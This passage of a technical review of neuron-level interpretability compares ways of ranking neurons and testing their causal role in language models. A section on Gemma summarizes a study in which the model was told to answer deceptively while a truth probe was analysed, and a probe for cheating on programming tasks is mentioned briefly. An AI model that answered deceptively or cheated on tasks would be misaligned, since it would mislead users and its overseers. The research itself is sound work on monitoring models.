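They compared two ways of changing the neurons. Zeroing, the simplest form of ablation, sets the top k activations to 0. Translation, in the geometric sense of shifting a point, moves them toward the values typical of another label:

$$h'_j = h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big) \quad \text{for each neuron } j \text{ in the top } k.$$

Here $z$ is the word's current label, $z'$ is the label to move toward, and $q_j(z)$ is neuron $j$'s average activation on training words with label $z$. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ depends only on the neuron's rank. It falls on a logarithmic scale from $\beta$ for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the last of the 768, so the intervention moves the supposedly important neurons the most. Antverg and Belinkov describe this as a generalization of work by Gonen and colleagues, who tried to change a word's language by shifting all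 neurons with the same coefficient.

Suppose a neuron averages 0.2 on present-tense verbs and 0.5 on past-tense ones, and has the value 0.25 on "sleeps". With a coefficient of 1, translation toward the past tense adds 0.3, which raises the value to 0.55, an ordinary value for a past-tense verb. The experiments used $\beta = 8$, so if the neuron ranks first, translation adds 2.4 and raises the value to 2.65, far beyond the average for either tense.

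Zeroing a neuron ignores the labels, and its effect depends on where zero lies relative to the neuron's usual values. If a neuron averages −0.3 on present-tense verbs and 0.3 on past-tense ones, setting it to zero, halfway between the two averages, removes the difference. If another averages 4.8 and 5.2, setting it to zero also removes the difference, but gives the neuron a value that may never occur in normal text. Any change in the output could then come from that unusual value rather than the lost tense difference.

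### Error rate and "correct lemma, wrong value"

The error rate is the share of words that the model predicts wrongly after the intervention. Antverg and Belinkov introduced a stricter measure, "correct lemma, wrong value" (CLWV), which is the share of all predictions that keep the word's lemma but change the intended property. If the original word is "makes" and the property is tense, "made" counts toward CLWV. "Make" doesn't, because it is still in the present tense, and "prepared" doesn't, because it is a different verb. All three count as errors. In their workshop paper, Antverg and Belinkov report successful changes such as "using" to "used" and "think" to "thought".

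CLWV cannot exceed the error rate, and the gap between them measures the damage to other information. As k grows, CLWV rises until it levels off, while the error rate keeps growing. Antverg and Belinkov summarize each curve by its saturation point, the first point from which the value grows by less than 5% twice in a row. A good ranking reaches saturation with few neurons, and has a high CLWV and a small gap at that point.

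This rule treats a curve that has not begun to rise the same as one that has levelled off. One of the published saturation points is at zero neurons, with a CLWV of zero. A ranking whose top neurons have no effect until enough of them are changed together could therefore score too low.

### What happened when they set neurons to zero

In most configurations, Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without raising the error rate, and 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12. The errors that did appear were seldom the intended kind. The model mostly predicted common words such as "and" or "if", then mostly meaningless punctuation once they had zeroed 600 to 700 neurons. The three rankings did about equally well, and in some configurations zeroing from the bottom of a list worked better than zeroing from the top.

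Zeroing a set of neurons without any effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use them. In layer 2, it made little difference which ranking the 400 neurons came from, and the top 400 and bottom 400 of the same ranking together cover the whole layer. If neither set did anything, the whole layer would do nothing. More plausibly, the model can do without either set as long as it keeps the rest of the layer.

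Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, found a similar weakness in other methods that remove information. They tested BERT on subject-verb agreement by hiding the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door" and changing how the vector at that position encodes the subject's number. Two methods tried to erase the number, and four tried to replace singular with plural or the reverse. All four replacement methods were more complete and more reliable than the two removal methods in every layer. These methods use a probe to change whole vectors, so the result applies to zeroing single neurons only by analogy. Still, it suggests that part of the difference between zeroing and translation comes from the kind of intervention and would appear with any ranking.

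### Translation and the three rankings

Translation had much stronger effects than setting neurons to zero. For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 neurons of the mean-difference ranking gave an error rate of 49% and a CLWV of 37%. Setting the same neurons to zero gave 1% and 0%. In every configuration, each ranking did better than the random and reversed orders. Random neurons raised the error rate slightly at most, and neurons from the bottom of a ranking had no effect.

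The table gives results for multilingual BERT in six of the 24 configurations. Each cell contains the CLWV at the saturation point and, in brackets, the number of neurons needed to reach that point.

| Property and layer | Probe weights | Greedy Gaussian | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 0.29 (50) | 0.25 (80) | 0.37 (50) |
| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 0.26 (130) | 0.16 (110) | 0.35 (60) |
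| Spanish number, layer 12 | 0.23 (150) | 0.16 (140) | 0.40 (80) |
| French number, layer 12 | 0.07 (110) | 0.11 (150) | 0.33 (120) |
| English number, layer 7 | 0.09 (50) | 0.07 (30) | 0.11 (50) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 0.51 (60) | 0.41 (120) | 0.46 (30) |

The mean-difference ranking has the highest CLWV in 19 of the 24 configurations and the probe-weight ranking in the other five. The mean-difference ranking also reaches its saturation point with fewer neurons than the probe-weight ranking in 20 of the 24. The greedy Gaussian ranking never has the highest CLWV and beats the probe-weight ranking in only two configurations. In the decoding tests, the greedy Gaussian ranking gave the best small sets of neurons, and the mean-difference ranking usually came third. Antverg and Belinkov conclude from this reversal that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but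 are not the same.

They also take the Gaussian ranking's poor results under translation as further evidence that it led in decoding because its classifier memorizes. But at small k the linear classifier also did better with the Gaussian ranking, so there must be another reason for these results.

The size of the effect also depends on the property. English number and French tense were hard to change with any ranking. The best CLWV for English number was 0.17, in layer 12 with 110 neurons, while the best for English tense was 0.51.

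### XLM-R and models of a single language

The mean difference's lead is less clear in other models. Antverg and Belinkov repeated the experiments with XLM-R, where the mean-difference and probe-weight rankings did about equally well. To break the tie, they used three monolingual models (English, Spanish and French). The next table averages the published CLWV figures over the 24 configurations. The numbers in brackets are how many times each ranking scored highest, excluding ties.

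| Model | Probe weights | Greedy Gaussian | Mean difference | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 0.21 (5) | 0.16 (0) | 0.25 (19) | 0 |
| XLM-R | 0.20 (8) | 0.09 (0) | 0.20 (11) | 5 |
| Single-language models | 0.36 (7) | 0.32 (2) | 0.36 (13) | 2 |

Antverg and Belinkov correctly report that the mean-difference ranking is superior in most of the single-language experiments. But the two rankings do equally well on average, because the probe-weight ranking sometimes wins by a lot. For French tense in layer 2 of the French model, the probe-weight ranking has a CLWV of 0.36, against 0.13 for the mean-difference ranking.

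English tense is the most consistent exception, with the probe-weight ranking beating the mean difference in all three layers of all three models tested on it. In multilingual BERT the margins are small, and the mean difference needs only about half as many neurons. But in layer 7 of XLM-R, the probe-weight ranking reaches 0.34 with 50 neurons, while the mean difference reaches only 0.09 with 60.

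The Gaussian ranking is weaker under translation across models, although the gap is small in the single-language ones. Whether the probe-weight or the mean-difference ranking does better depends on the model and the property. A researcher who tried only English tense would have preferred the probe-weight ranking.

### Does translation favour the mean-difference ranking?

Translation moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its average values for the two labels, and the mean-difference ranking sorts neurons by that same difference. The test may therefore favour this ranking regardless of which neurons the model uses. This is an inference from the formula, and Antverg and Belinkov do not discuss this possible bias. Fan and colleagues make a similar criticism of testing rankings with a classifier.

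With two labels, the total movement of the vector is the sum of $\alpha_j\,|q_j(z') - q_j(z)|$ over the top k neurons. The coefficients depend only on rank, so they are the same for every ranking. The sum is largest when the biggest coefficients multiply the biggest differences, which is how the mean-difference ranking pairs them, so no other ranking can move the vector further with the same k and $\beta$. If the model's output changed simply because the vector had moved a long way, the mean-difference ranking would have the highest error rate. Its error rate was in fact significantly higher than those of the other two rankings.

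Translation can miss a neuron that the model uses, because it never moves a neuron whose average is the same for both labels. In the earlier three-neuron example, the averages of neurons 1, 2 and 3 differ between the tenses by 2, 0 and 1 units, and neuron 2 is useful only for cancelling the noise in neuron 1. Suppose translation uses a coefficient of 8 for the first neuron in a ranking and 5 for the second. The mean-difference ranking and the unpenalized probe-weight ranking both put neuron 1 first, so translation moves it by 16 units in either case. The mean-difference ranking puts neuron 3 second, and it moves by 5 units. The probe-weight ranking puts neuron 2 second, and it moves by 5 × 0 = 0. Now suppose the model computes tense as the probe does, by subtracting 0.9 times neuron 2 from neuron 1. Lowering neuron 2 by 5 units would then raise the model's estimate by 4.5, so the model uses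 neuron 2 even though translation doesn't move it.

This probably hurts the Gaussian ranking most. It selects neurons by how much they improve prediction, so its list can include noise-cancelling neurons and neurons that differ between the tenses only in their variance. Translation barely changes the activations of either kind. Greedy selection also skips copies of neurons it has already chosen, so those copies are not translated and still encode the original tense. A good list for decoding could therefore fail this test even if the model used every neuron on it.

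The reversed mean-difference ranking has the same problem. Its top neurons have the smallest differences in mean activation between labels, so translation hardly changes their activations, and finding no effect gives little evidence about whether the model uses them.

The results for English tense, however, suggest that distance alone doesn't decide the outcome. In layer 7 of XLM-R, using the mean-difference ranking moved the vector at least as far as using the probe-weight ranking, but its CLWV was about a quarter as high. This may be because XLM-R has a group of neurons whose values vary widely, and moving them could garble the word without changing its tense. The same neurons may also explain why XLM-R's top neurons for different attributes overlap so much.

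The bias also matters less for some purposes. Someone who plans to edit a model by translation wants the neurons that work best with translation, and these results recommend the mean difference as a default. The claim that the mean difference finds more of the neurons the model uses needs a test that doesn't share its formula. There are two fairly direct ways to get one:

- Equalize the movement. Divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, then scale the steps so that every ranking moves the vector by the same total distance. If the mean difference keeps its lead, its choice of neurons is the reason. If the lead disappears, the longer steps produced it.
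- Copy real activations. Take two sentences that differ only in tense, such as "he sleeps" and "he slept", and overwrite the top k activations of one verb with those of the other. This needs neither label averages nor a step size, every neuron takes a value that it has on real text, and neuron 2 can move too. Canby and colleagues describe interchange interventions of this general kind, which others have built from pairs of sentences that differ in a single property.

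In the second test, neurons with large differences still move further on average, but only as far as they do in normal text.

### The same test on another task

In a follow-up study, *IDANI*, Antverg, Ben-David and Belinkov (2022) used the same form of translation to try to improve a classifier's accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of text. They fine-tuned BERT on one kind of text, such as airline reviews, and tested it on another, such as DVD reviews. They ranked the neurons of the last layer by how well they distinguish the two kinds of text. They then moved the top neurons of each DVD review toward the airline average and passed the result to the unchanged classifier. Accuracy should improve if the shift removes what was unfamiliar about the text and leaves the rest unchanged.

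The experiments used 52 such pairs, covering sentiment, logical inference between sentences, and finding the aspects of a product that a review mentions. With the best k and $\beta$ for each pair, the mean-difference ranking beat the probe-weight ranking in 47 of the 52, with an average gain of 1.77 points compared with 0.93. With fixed settings of $\beta = 8$ and $k = 50$, the two rankings tied at an average gain of 0.25 points. The mean-difference ranking improved results on 21 pairs and worsened them on nine, while the probe-weight ranking improved results on 23 and worsened them on seven.

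Antverg and colleagues take the 47 wins as agreement with the earlier result. But they chose the best settings by looking at the test results, which helps a ranking more if its results vary more between settings. The mean difference moves the vector furthest, which may make its results vary more. The tie at fixed settings is closer to what a user would get without labelled data for tuning. Since the study uses the same translation formula, it can't show whether the formula favours the mean difference.

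The results depend heavily on the settings. In one domain pair, changing fewer than 50 neurons would have worked better, while in another the gains continued up to about 100. Antverg and colleagues found no single best k or $\beta$ and recommend choosing both on labelled data from the new domain where possible.

### Step size, languages and automatic tags

In the grammar experiments, Antverg and Belinkov tried values of $\beta$ from 1 to 12 on development data separate from the test data. Higher values raised CLWV but also widened the gap between it and the error rate, so they chose 8 as a balance and used it for all three rankings. If the probe-weight ranking worked best at 10 and the mean-difference ranking at 6, using 8 for both would put each at a disadvantage, possibly by different amounts.

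A comparison at one step size may also not hold at another. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) changes single entries of attention-head outputs in Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 by varying amounts and measures the model's score for the correct next word. The effects are nonlinear and differ from neuron to neuron. Doubling the step can more than double one neuron's effect and barely increase another's, so their order can change. Plotting CLWV against $\beta$ for each ranking would show whether the rankings keep the same order across step sizes.

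After an intervention, the model may predict a word that was not in the sentence, so no hand-made label exists for it. Antverg and Belinkov therefore used spaCy, an automatic language analysis tool, to find each predicted word's lemma and grammatical value. Of their nine languages, spaCy supported only English, Spanish and French. They could test number and tense in all three, and gender in Spanish and French. With three layers each, that makes the 24 configurations, compared with 156 in the decoding experiments. They could not test Hindi part of speech, where the Gaussian classifier did exceptionally well, or Russian animacy, where it failed. The results also do not cover Finnish or Turkish, which build words quite differently from the three languages tested.

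Software errors also affect the scores. If the software assigned "sought" to the wrong verb, a successful change from "seeks" would count as a failure. A false success is rarer, because the model must switch to another form of the same word and the software must then mislabel its tense. The errors are therefore more likely to lower CLWV than to raise it. They should affect all rankings about equally, so comparisons between rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute scores. Very small differences, such as 0.26 against 0.25 for Spanish number in layer 7, still mean little.

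CLWV also counts any wrong value as a success. If a property has only two values, the wrong value must be the one the translation aimed at. But Spanish verbs have several tenses, so a shift toward the past that produced a future form would also count. A stricter measure would require the predicted word to have the label $z'$.

### Errors outside the intended property

In the Spanish gender example, the model got 49% of the words wrong, but only 37% changed gender and kept their lemma. The other 12 points, about a quarter of the errors, were words that changed in some other way. Antverg and Belinkov found this gap relatively wide for the mean-difference ranking and infer that the ranking also selects neurons that the model uses for other attributes. The formula also gives this ranking longer steps, which would produce the same pattern. Equalizing the movement across rankings would help to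 separate the two explanations.

Canby and colleagues measure side effects directly. They train separate validation probes, on data that the intervention never used, and apply them to the vector before and after the change. Completeness is how close the probe for the targeted property comes to the intended answer. Selectivity, which here has nothing to do with control tasks, is how little the probes for other properties change:

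$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*), \qquad \text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{before}})}{m}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. $\hat{P}$ is the probe's output after the change, $P^*$ is the intended output, and $m$ is the largest shift possible from the starting probabilities. The overall score, called reliability, is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so a method can't score well by doing nothing or by destroying everything.

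In the example of the boy and the keys, suppose an intervention tries to make the subject plural. Afterwards, the probe for the subject's number gives plural a probability of 0.90, so completeness is 0.90. The probe for the number of the other noun, "keys", originally gave plural a probability of 0.95. That probability should stay the same, but it falls to 0.70. The shift is 0.25 out of a possible 0.95, so selectivity is about 0.74 and reliability is about 0.81.

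Every method they tested traded off completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable in all layers. The gap that Antverg and Belinkov found is therefore not limited to translating neurons. The more reliable methods also changed BERT's behaviour more, which suggests that an intervention with no effect on the output may have failed to change the property. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same scores to Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. Its method reaches perfect completeness, but another method has fewer side effects on one set of agreement sentences.

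## Why a neuron can carry information the model does not use

Antverg and Belinkov found through interventions that the neurons most useful to a probe for predicting a property are often not the ones that most affect the model's output when modified. Later layers may not use an informative neuron, the neuron may track something correlated with the property, or other neurons may carry the same signal.

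### Later layers may ignore the neuron

To add a model to the three-neuron example, suppose the next layer computes its own tense score from neuron 3 alone, so that $y = x_3$.

| Neuron | Unpenalized probe weight | Change in $y$ when the neuron rises by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −9.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1 |

The probe ranks neuron 3 last, although neuron 3 is the only neuron that affects the model. The probe separates the tenses with 99% accuracy, mostly by using neurons 1 and 2, while the model's own score separates them only 69% of the time. The probe's weights do not depend on what the next layer does.

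Correlating each neuron with the model's output doesn't show which neurons the model uses either. Neuron 1 and $y$ are both higher on past-tense verbs, so they correlate at about 0.32 across all verbs, even though changing neuron 1 never changes $y$.

Training puts little pressure on a network to remove information it no longer uses. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running representation, so information that an early layer used stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

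Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found such leftover information in a 12-layer vision transformer that they had fine-tuned to count shapes in an image. The model has one activation vector for each image patch and one for the CLS token, a summary position from which it predicts the count. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the count from single vectors. They also copied vectors between runs on images with different numbers of objects and checked whether the model's answer changed.

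In the final layers, a probe predicts the count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's vector no longer changes the answer. A probe on the CLS token passes 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but replacing the token's vector changes the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the model stops moving information from the patches to the CLS token near the end. In the middle layers, the model may still be adding information to the CLS token, which would weaken the effect of replacing it.

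They also found that patch vectors in the middle layers predict the total count only weakly, yet copying one object's patch vector from a two-object image into a one-object image makes the model answer 2. A ranking by decodability would place these vectors low even though they affect the answer.

A model can use neurons that look nearly useless alone if it adds up many weak signals. Suppose 100 independent neurons each average a quarter of a standard deviation higher on past-tense verbs than on other verbs. The best cutoff on any one of them classifies 55% of verbs correctly, but the best cutoff on their sum classifies 89% correctly. A model that computes the sum uses all 100 neurons. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images and replaced whole vectors, so their study doesn't show how often single neurons carry information the model doesn't use, or how often the model uses neurons that look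 uninformative.

A probe can also be so accurate at every layer that its scores don't help locate where the model uses the information. According to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on full activation vectors scored 100% at each of the 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

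### The neuron may follow a correlate

*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Suppose a neuron is 1 on common words and 0 on rare ones, and a dataset contains equal numbers of nouns and function words such as "the" and "of". If 90% of the function words are common but only 20% of the nouns are, the rule "1 means function word" is right 85% of the time. If both groups had the same share of common words, the rule would be right 50% of the time.

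The model may well use this neuron, for instance to make common words more likely in its predictions. Changing the neuron then changes the output by affecting how common the predicted words are. If we only count changed predictions, the intervention would therefore seem to confirm a ranking for part of speech. Antverg and Belinkov partly guard against this problem by requiring that a word keep its lemma and change only the intended property.

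### Copies hide one another

When several neurons carry the same signal, even ablation can give the wrong ranking. Suppose the output is

$$y = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2) + 0.1\,x_3,$$

and all three neurons have the value 1.

| Neurons set to zero | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 |
| Neuron 1 | 1.1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1.0 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | 0.1 |

Ablating one neuron at a time ranks neuron 3 first and ties neurons 1 and 2 at zero, although together they account for ten times as much of the output as neuron 3. Ranking by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in each neuron, fails in the same way because $x_1 + x_2$ is 2, so a small change in either neuron leaves the first term at its cap of 1. Testing every pair would solve this case, but a layer of 768 neurons has 294,528 pairs, and some signals may have more than two copies.

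Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that a network with enough capacity can become robust to dropout during training by copying the information in one unit to several others. The network then tolerates the loss of any one copy, but not of all of them.

An ablation can also understate what a neuron normally does, because later layers can compensate for it. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) describes models that recover from ablations in early layers this way.

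Ablating selective neurons occasionally improves the model. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating neurons selective for the agent of a sentence (whoever performs the action) lowered performance by 2.9% and 1.9% in the two smaller models and raised it by 1.9% and 14.4% in the two larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models develop redundant or interfering representations. Redundancy can explain an effect near zero but not a gain of 14.4%, so some interference seems necessary to explain that gain.

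### Image classifiers, the sentiment neuron and amnesic probing

Morcos and colleagues tested whether neurons that respond to one class matter more than others. For each unit of an image classifier, they computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on pictures of cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error grew.

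In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Part of this negative correlation may come from pooling the layers, because selectivity rises with depth and ablation does more damage in early layers. Morcos and colleagues checked each layer separately and found that the early layers produced most of the negative correlation, while later layers showed no relationship.

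Removing units one at a time can miss their effect, because other units may carry copies of the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this objection and cites a study in which removing several units together suggested that selectivity helps. Averaging over classes can also hide an effect. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on one class out of 1,000, overall accuracy falls by 0.02 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that individual units matter more than random directions for particular classes, even though the difference in overall accuracy is small.

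Researchers later trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), this work shows that networks don't need selective units. An ordinary network may still use the ones it has, since a network may rely on selective units in one training run and solve the task differently in another.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, re-examined the "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues had found in a language model trained on Amazon reviews. On a set of short film reviews, a classifier using all the model's neurons was 91.76% accurate. Its accuracy was 91.87% without the sentiment neuron and 88.52% with that neuron alone. On three other sets of reviews, deleting the neuron lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points. Most random sets of 100 neurons did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

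A score of 88.52% is high for one neuron, so that neuron does carry information about sentiment. But the other neurons hold nearly all the same information, which refutes the claim that sentiment resides only in that neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the classifier each time and never changed the language model's activations, so they didn't test whether the model uses the neuron when it predicts text.

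In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about a property from a model's activations. Their method trains a linear probe for the property, removes the directions that the probe uses from every activation vector, and repeats this with a new probe until no probe beats guessing. Each direction is a weighted combination of all the neurons, so the method does not single out individual neurons. They then had BERT predict words from the altered vectors of its last layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

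BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly before any change, because it could see them. The next table gives all accuracies in percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.00 (11.44) | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.50 (13.22) | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
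| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.34 (31.76) | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entities | 93.53 (86.09) | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 (59.25) | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 (58.51) | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

A probe can predict phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, but removing the information about them does not hurt BERT's word prediction. BERT does appear to use part-of-speech information, because removing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by about 4. Removing syntactic relations lowers accuracy by 87 points, but this is much weaker evidence than the size of the drop suggests, because removing 738 random directions already lowers it by 82.

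BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and simply carry them to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers. They also report no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction, but they compared only six properties, so a rank correlation would have had to be about 0.89 or higher to be statistically significant.

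Deleting a property in one layer doesn't always keep it out of later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 tags in one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. They stress that their method removes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers may rebuild the property from what is left.

### A truth probe in Gemma

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, directly tested a probe's weights against a model's behaviour. They gave Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Their probe is a direction in layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

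They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are learned directions and not neurons. With 16,384 such features, the autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a sum, $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its activation on the current input. The probe's score then becomes

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i),$$

so $|w^\top d_i|$ takes the place of a neuron's absolute weight. (If every $d_i$ pointed along a single neuron, this would be the usual probe-weight ranking.) They ranked the features again by gradient, meaning by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a small change in $f_i$.

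The two lists shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Chance would give 0.02 and 2.4, so the rankings are related, but the overlap is small. Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted chosen features from the activations and counted how many answers flipped. Subtracting 16 features that were on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and subtracting 54 flipped 27%. These shared features came from longer lists, since the two top-16 lists share only two. Subtracting features that were high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and subtracting random features flipped 1%.

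Some of this advantage is built into the design. The shared features qualified partly because the same True-or-False output was sensitive to them, while the probe-only features had to lack that sensitivity. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. A comparison that includes several other ways of choosing 16 features is more informative:

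| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mask that accounts for activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Top of the probe's ranking | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The gradient ranking did no better than the probe's, so output sensitivity alone doesn't explain the success of the shared set. The best set came from a mask that Tiwari and colleagues trained to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible, without using the model's answers. The mask works better than the probe's ranking because ablating a feature changes the probe's score by $f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$, the product of the feature's activation and its alignment with the probe, whereas the probe's ranking uses only the alignment. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation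 of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. Ranking by alignment would put these two in the wrong order, much as unstandardized activations distort a ranking of neurons.

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the model does use what the probe found, or something closely tied to it. But the probe's weights are a poor measure of how much each feature contributes. The study is therefore weaker evidence against probes than its title suggests, and stronger evidence against judging a feature's importance by its weight alone.

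The features also control something narrower than truth. In one run on 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model had answered "True" 710 times, so far more of those answers could flip, but they also flipped at a higher rate (12% against 4%). Features that favour the word "True" would produce the same pattern. The effect peaked at 31% of answers with 96 shared features ablated and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

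Tiwari and colleagues left out a second probe, an ordinary logistic regression, because its top-ranked features depended too much on the penalty. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty strength, but as the penalty grew, the Jaccard overlap between its top 30 features and those of the unpenalized probe fell from 0.62 to 0.43 and then to 0.07. A similar analysis of a probe for cheating on programming tasks, in Qwen3-8B, failed at an earlier stage because the autoencoder's features preserved only 26% of that probe's score, so ablating them revealed little about the original probe. The main result is from a preprint that studied one layer of one model with one autoencoder.

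### Neurons that fire with a fact and neurons that write it

A probe on a neuron's activation detects when the neuron fires, but not what its output weights add to the running representation. Suppose two neurons are equally good inputs to a probe for tense, and both have the value 2 whenever a verb is in the past tense. Suppose also that the model stores tense along a direction $t$ of length 1. If the first neuron's output weights have a component of 0.6 along $t$ and the second's have none, the first adds 1.2 to the model's representation of tense and the second adds nothing.

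*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares what neurons respond to with what they write in OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes can recover the state of the board from the model's activations. Singh and colleagues trained decision trees, which are sets of yes-or-no rules, to predict each feedforward neuron's activation from the board. For the flipping of the piece on square G2, they ranked neurons by how well the trees predicted their firing. They then checked whether each neuron's output weights point along the direction for "G2 belongs to the opponent". Of the top four neurons, two write that fact and two do something else related to G2.

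This example covers a single event and four neurons, so it illustrates the distinction without measuring how often it matters. Singh and colleagues also ablated neurons whose trees matched a particular pattern of pieces that makes a move legal. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern was present, and by 0.031 when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore contribute to the behaviour that their rules describe, but they also contribute, less strongly, when a different pattern makes the move legal.

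OthelloGPT also shows that a network can store some information without a spare copy. A linear probe on layer 5 recovered the state of each square with 99.4% accuracy. After Singh and colleagues removed the probe's directions and trained a new probe, accuracy was 33%, which is chance for three possible states.

### When the probe moves and the model's answer does not

Harada and Hamada (2026, *Psychological Concept Neurons*) measured how an intervention on neurons affected both a probe and a model's answers. They used 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits, such as extraversion. For each trait, they ranked the feedforward neurons of Llama 3 8B by how well high activation distinguished that trait's statements from the others. To push a statement towards another trait, they raised that trait's neurons to unusually high values and lowered those of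 the correct trait.

The changes did affect the probe more than the model. Changing 30% of the neurons in layer 16 made the probe predict the target trait in over 80% of cases for some traits. But when the model itself had to name the trait, changing layer 16 alone almost never made it answer with the target. Changing 30% of the neurons in all layers succeeded in up to about half of the cases, and often produced an unintended trait.

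Harada and Hamada suggest that other parts of the model counteract the change. Their probe also had an easier test than the model. It classified activations from the layer they had altered, while the model's answer came only after all the remaining layers, and they used the same 60 statements to train the probe and choose the neurons. The model answered with a single label from a fixed list, so the study doesn't show how these neurons affect the personality that appears in ordinary conversation.

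### Neurons that do matter

Neurons that carry information often affect the output too. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studied neurons that distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word such as "match". In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating these neurons changed the predicted word probabilities three to five times as much as ablating matched groups of other neurons. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The changes were small in absolute terms in all the models.

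A neuron can fire strongly on a language without affecting the model's output, so *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranked neurons by activation times gradient. Ablating neurons selective for Chinese hurt the model's handling of Chinese more than English in all 17 models tested, but ablating neurons selective for English hurt English more than Chinese in only five.

### Is encoding worth studying in itself?

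A researcher may legitimately want to know only what a layer encodes, whether or not the model uses it. That is enough to claim that a property is decodable, compare how much information two layers offer to the same classifier, or use a probe as a monitor. Localizing a behaviour and choosing neurons to edit or prune depend on whether the model uses the information, so a paper that claims only encoding shouldn't call its top neurons "responsible for" a behaviour.

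Even after an intervention, we still need to ask what a vector encodes. Huang and Chang note that replacing a vector can show that it affects the answer without showing whether it carries the count or some intermediate signal. Elazar and colleagues use probing as the first step of their method because they reason that a model can't use a property that a probe can't predict. This holds only if the probe can detect every form of encoding that the model can use. Suppose two independent neurons are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a verb is in the past tense exactly when they differ. A logistic probe learns a weight of zero for both neurons and can only guess the tense, but a later layer with a nonlinear unit can compute it perfectly.

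## Protocols for testing a neuron-level claim

Gao and colleagues claimed that a tiny set of neurons both detects and drives hallucination in chat models. Cavus and colleagues audited this claim with five diagnostics.

### The claim about hallucination neurons

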